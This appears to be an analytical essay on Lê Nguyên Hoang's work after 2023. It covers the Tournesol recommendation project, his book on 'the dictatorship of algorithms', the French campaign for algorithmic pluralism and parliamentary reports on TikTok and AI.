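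Limiting each account's power doesn't correct for the underrepresentation of some groups. If women made up 10% of contributors and all of them disliked a video that every man liked, then with enough voters the 20% quantile would still fall among the men's scores, and the video would do well. Hoang's team considered giving underrepresented groups more weight, and also giving experts more say on technical subjects, which would move Tournesol further from equal votes. Solidago's 2024 voting formula included neither adjustment.

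The formula halves the weight of private judgments because outsiders can't check them. Contributors who keep their judgment of a video private because they fear their government or employer therefore have half as much influence on its score as equally trusted contributors who can speak openly.

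## From 2023: a book, interviews and policy campaigns

Hoang wrote *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms") with the science communicator Jean-Lou Fourquet. Tallandier, a Paris publisher, released it on 21 March 2024, nearly sixteen months after ChatGPT came out. Its title is almost as alarming as "AI kills", which forum readers had talked Hoang and El Mhamdi out of using for their book in 2019.

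### *La dictature des algorithmes*

Hoang and Fourquet argue that dangerous algorithms have controlled people's attention for a decade while the public ignored the problem. According to the publisher's description, these systems' only objective is to capture as much of people's time as possible and turn it into profit. The harms listed include isolation, compulsive use of social media, worse mental health, mass online harassment, political polarisation and calls to hatred.

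Hoang and Fourquet also object to multinational companies and authoritarian states controlling these algorithms, which they argue has badly weakened democracies and human rights. They want a democratic digital transition, in which societies take back control of the algorithms.

*Le fabuleux chantier* was about making AI beneficial in general, with recommendation algorithms as the most urgent case. The 2024 book is mainly about those algorithms and puts more weight on who controls them. Control and alignment are separate problems. A company could tune its recommendations to help people sleep and learn without asking them, which would be good for users but not democratic. Users could also vote for an algorithm that keeps them up at night. Tournesol is an attempt to address both problems.

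### Interviews, and Hoang's view of generative AI

Two episodes of the podcast *Le Futurologue*, probably from 2024, introduced Hoang to listeners who may never have watched Science4All. The online magazine Polytechnique Insights lists him as a contributor and as president of Tournesol. He also sits on the data and AI ethics committee of Orange, the French telecoms company. He can advise the company directly there, but this affects public discussion only if Orange publishes the advice or visibly acts on it.

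Some people credit him by name. In a May 2026 LinkedIn post, *L'IA n'est pas sans danger*, Maisonneuve (2026) put Hoang first among the experts on AI's dangers who inspire him. He praised the channel's scientific resources, noted that recommendation algorithms are AI too, and said Hoang's work helps people understand the invisible damage these algorithms do to democracies. This is Hoang's main argument. However, the post is only one person's opinion, and Maisonneuve was already looking for critics of AI.

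Hoang's public priorities seem to have changed little since 2020. While the news was full of chatbots, he wrote a book about video recommendation systems, which the publisher's description calls dangerous for humanity. He may still have worried about superintelligence or human extinction. His earlier case for short-term alignment was partly about preparing for very capable systems, and someone who still held that view could have written the same book.

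Generative AI arguably makes recommendation algorithms more important, because it can produce false text and video in industrial quantities and run masses of fake accounts whose clicks push that material up the rankings. The philosopher Anne Alombert gave this reason in March 2024 in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, a note for the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy of which she was a member. She also expected people to get some of their information through chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine bypasses YouTube's home page, so Hoang's focus on YouTube may matter less over time. His definition of short-term alignment still works, though, because it covers any widely used AI system, which now includes chatbots.

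### Algorithmic pluralism

No large platform had to use Tournesol's scores, but a law could change that. Algorithmic pluralism is the policy idea that users should be able to choose among recommendation algorithms, including ones the platform doesn't run.

Suppose a video app has 500 videos it could show a user. Today the app's own algorithm ranks them. Under algorithmic pluralism, the user could pick an outside service in the settings to rank them instead. The app would send the list to that service and show the videos in the order the service returns. The company would still host the videos and remove illegal ones.

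Alombert calls for this kind of "unbundling" and compares it to France Télécom having to let competitors use its copper lines. She imagines political parties, newspapers, universities and groups of amateurs each offering a recommendation service with published criteria. Users could choose one, as people choose between the newspapers *Le Figaro* and *L'Humanité*, or switch between several. In return, platforms might receive a fee that small services could afford.

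Alombert cites Tournesol as practical evidence that citizens can run a recommendation system based on the quality of videos instead of clicks. This is the clearest trace of Hoang's work in a French policy document, though a limited one. She doesn't name Hoang, and only one of her 34 footnotes is to Tournesol. For the harms of recommendation algorithms, she relies on other sources, including Amnesty International and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. For unbundling, she draws on Maria Luisa Stasi of Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression. She also mentions other systems, such as the social network Bluesky, where users can choose feeds built by outsiders. Tournesol gives her a good example of collective judgment, but her proposal would have been the same without it.

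Tournesol also matches her proposal less closely than she suggests. She hopes such systems will promote good content that few people have seen, but Tournesol's scoring holds such videos back until enough contributors have compared them. She wants many services with different criteria, whereas Tournesol combines its contributors' judgments into a single score meant to serve the general interest.

Algorithmic pluralism would not guarantee alignment either. Alombert accepts that people who want TikTok's recommendations should be able to keep them, so the insomniac who watches alarming videos at midnight could go on using the algorithm that keeps them awake. If most people never open the settings, the default algorithm will matter far more than the alternatives. Pluralism most helps people who already know they want something different, and they are also the most likely to have installed Tournesol's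 extension.

#### The appeal in *Le Monde*

On 25 September 2024, more than 80 people and organisations signed Le Monde's *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024). They asked for settings that let users adjust how a platform recommends and moderates content, and for rules that let third parties add their own services to social networks. They wanted regulators to do for social networks and generative AI what they had already done for telephone companies.

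The Tournesol association signed, though Hoang did not sign under his own name. Other signatories included Alombert, Article 19, the heads of Radio France and Arte France, a former minister, and the president of Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. Tournesol's signature shows that it belonged to this coalition and supported its demands, but not that it started the campaign or wrote any of the text. The repeated comparison with telecoms suggests that much of the thinking came from people who had worked on competition and networks, whereas Hoang's background is in the security of machine learning.

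#### The TikTok inquiry

A year later, in 2025, the idea of algorithmic pluralism reached the French parliament. A National Assembly committee heard 178 people about the psychological effects of TikTok on minors. *Les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (Miller, 2025), by the committee's rapporteur, treated algorithmic pluralism as a major issue for democracy and society. Miller called it indispensable when she presented her recommendations at the National Assembly. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the inquiry recommended a duty of algorithmic pluralism in EU law, inspired by the principle of media pluralism.

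At least six signatories of the appeal in *Le Monde* gave evidence: Marc Faddoul, director of the non-profit AI Forensics; the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul; the law professor Célia Zolynski; Bruno Patino of Arte France; and Gilles Babinet and Jean Cattan of the Conseil national du numérique. Hoang was not at Abiteboul's hearing, Faddoul's round table or the round table on regulating platforms. Among the algorithm specialists, Faddoul has a documented effect on the text, as Miller quotes his view that only the strength of the European single market could make the platforms give way.

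Tournesol may have influenced the inquiry indirectly. In its note for the hearing, the Conseil national du numérique (2025) linked to Alombert's essay, in which she cites Tournesol and compares citizen recommendation with media pluralism. A member of the committee could have followed that link, but the council also linked to work by the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and to an American essay on replacing platforms with open protocols. Media pluralism is also a familiar principle in broadcasting, so Miller could have applied it to algorithms without reading Alombert. There is good evidence that Tournesol and the inquiry shared an idea, which several witnesses had publicly endorsed before they testified.

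The recommendation would be hard to put into practice. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to let users turn off recommendations based on profiling, and Miller accuses TikTok of complying in a misleading way. A company could similarly undermine an outside algorithm, for example by making it slow or hard to find. Regulators would need enough staff to catch this. The head of Arcom, the French media regulator, told the inquiry that the agency had the equivalent of 23 full-time staff working on the Act, compared with about 60 in Germany.

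Pressure has worked before, however. TikTok withdrew its rewards scheme for TikTok Lite users after the European Commission opened an investigation. But removing one feature is easier than sharing control of the main algorithm.

### Reports on AI in general

Recommendation algorithms were less prominent in two French reports on AI from 2024. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission published *AI* (2024), a report on national strategy, in the same month that Hoang and Fourquet's book came out. In the introduction, the commission noted that AI tools were already everywhere and presented generative AI as a major turning point. Pause IA, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, criticised the commission for neglecting recommendation AI.

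Hoang had been making a similar complaint about universities and industry since 2020. The complaint is notable coming from Pause IA, which is mostly concerned with future systems. Worries about superintelligence and about recommendation algorithms, which Crépel and Cardon found at opposite ends of English-language news coverage, therefore came together in French campaigning as well as in Hoang's own work. But the agreement alone doesn't show that Pause IA got the point from him, since by 2024 it could have come from several other people.

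The other report, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), came from the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin wrote about a dozen pages on human-level AI and existential risk, and only a page or two on the cognitive effects of AI in an attention economy. They sorted views on existential risk into three camps: pessimists who want a moratorium or even transhumanism, moderate pessimists who think prevention can work, and optimists who see no such threat.

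Hoang doesn't fit neatly into any of these camps, because his main argument holds even if existential risk is negligible. In a later section, Sabatou and colleagues ask whether society is becoming a "civilisation of goldfish", an apparent allusion to Patino's book *La civilisation du poisson rouge*. Hoang also covers these subjects, but that is the weakest kind of link between his work and theirs.

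### Others who made similar arguments in French

Faddoul was discussing these questions with French politicians a year before Hoang and Fourquet's book came out. He gave evidence to a senate inquiry on 13 March 2023, according to the Sénat's *La tactique TikTok* (2023). AI Forensics gives politicians evidence about particular products by investigating how platforms' algorithms behave. Tournesol is more useful as a demonstration of an alternative.

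In an earlier book, *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes*, Arthur Grimonpont (2022) argued that people had handed the organisation of social, political and cultural life to private platforms, and proposed a democratic approach to information. It appeared sixteen months before *La dictature des algorithmes*, and the two titles mean nearly the same thing. French readers could have found the argument in either book. Grimonpont later signed the appeal in *Le Monde*.

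These dates don't show who influenced whom. Hoang had been making the case in French since at least 2019, so Grimonpont or Faddoul could have learned something from his videos, but both could also have drawn on the large English-language literature on platforms. The dates do rule out crediting Hoang's 2024 book with introducing the argument to French readers or politicians.

French speakers have also had sources other than Hoang on more advanced AI. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French non-profit, works on the risks of general-purpose AI. Thibaut Giraud, Hoang's partner on the Axiome podcast, has explained language models on his own channel, Monsieur Phi. A French viewer who became worried about superintelligence after ChatGPT may well have heard about it from one of them or from the news, and might never have seen Hoang's older videos.

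### Are the warnings overstated?

Hoang and Fourquet's word "dictatorship" describes who makes a platform's rules better than it describes how much control the algorithm has over viewers. People can close an app, search for something else or install another recommendation system, and the Ipsos survey suggests that many young viewers do search for themselves. But users don't elect the people who decide how a platform ranks videos, and they usually can't inspect the ranking, which is a serious problem even if the algorithm controls only part of what they watch.

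The evidence for harm is also less settled than the publisher suggests by describing the consequences as well identified. Miller calls TikTok's effects on minors devastating, but she also says that researchers have not documented them well enough, that the correlation is certain but causation is harder to establish, and that experts disagree about whether to call heavy use an addiction. Distressed teenagers may watch more distressing videos because they already feel bad, and the videos may then make them feel worse, but a correlation can't separate these two effects. In a contribution printed with the inquiry's report, the deputy Anne Genetet pointed out that TikTok can help young people with schoolwork and give them access to culture. She saw its harms as part of a wider problem of loneliness that also involves video games and streaming.

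One reply is that outside researchers are at a disadvantage. The platforms hold the most useful data, and the inquiry heard complaints about how little of it they share. Families also testified that once a child had reacted to one sad or self-harming video, the app supplied many more. This testimony can't show how common the pattern is, but it shows that the danger is real, and it is good evidence for restricting such recommendations for minors. The broader claim, that recommendation algorithms have gravely weakened whole democracies, needs different evidence, such as experiments that change people's feeds for months and measure the effect on their political views.

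Sabatou and colleagues were sceptical about extinction. They argued that because human-level AI was possible but not certain, catastrophes that depend on it were less likely still. That logic is correct. If human-level AI had a 50% chance of being developed and then a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 5%. But few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and Hoang and El Mhamdi had already argued in 2019 that much smaller probabilities justified extreme worry. Sabatou and colleagues also thought that progress in AI would probably reach plateaus. Two years later, it has not slowed down, which makes the chance of human-level AI harder to dismiss.
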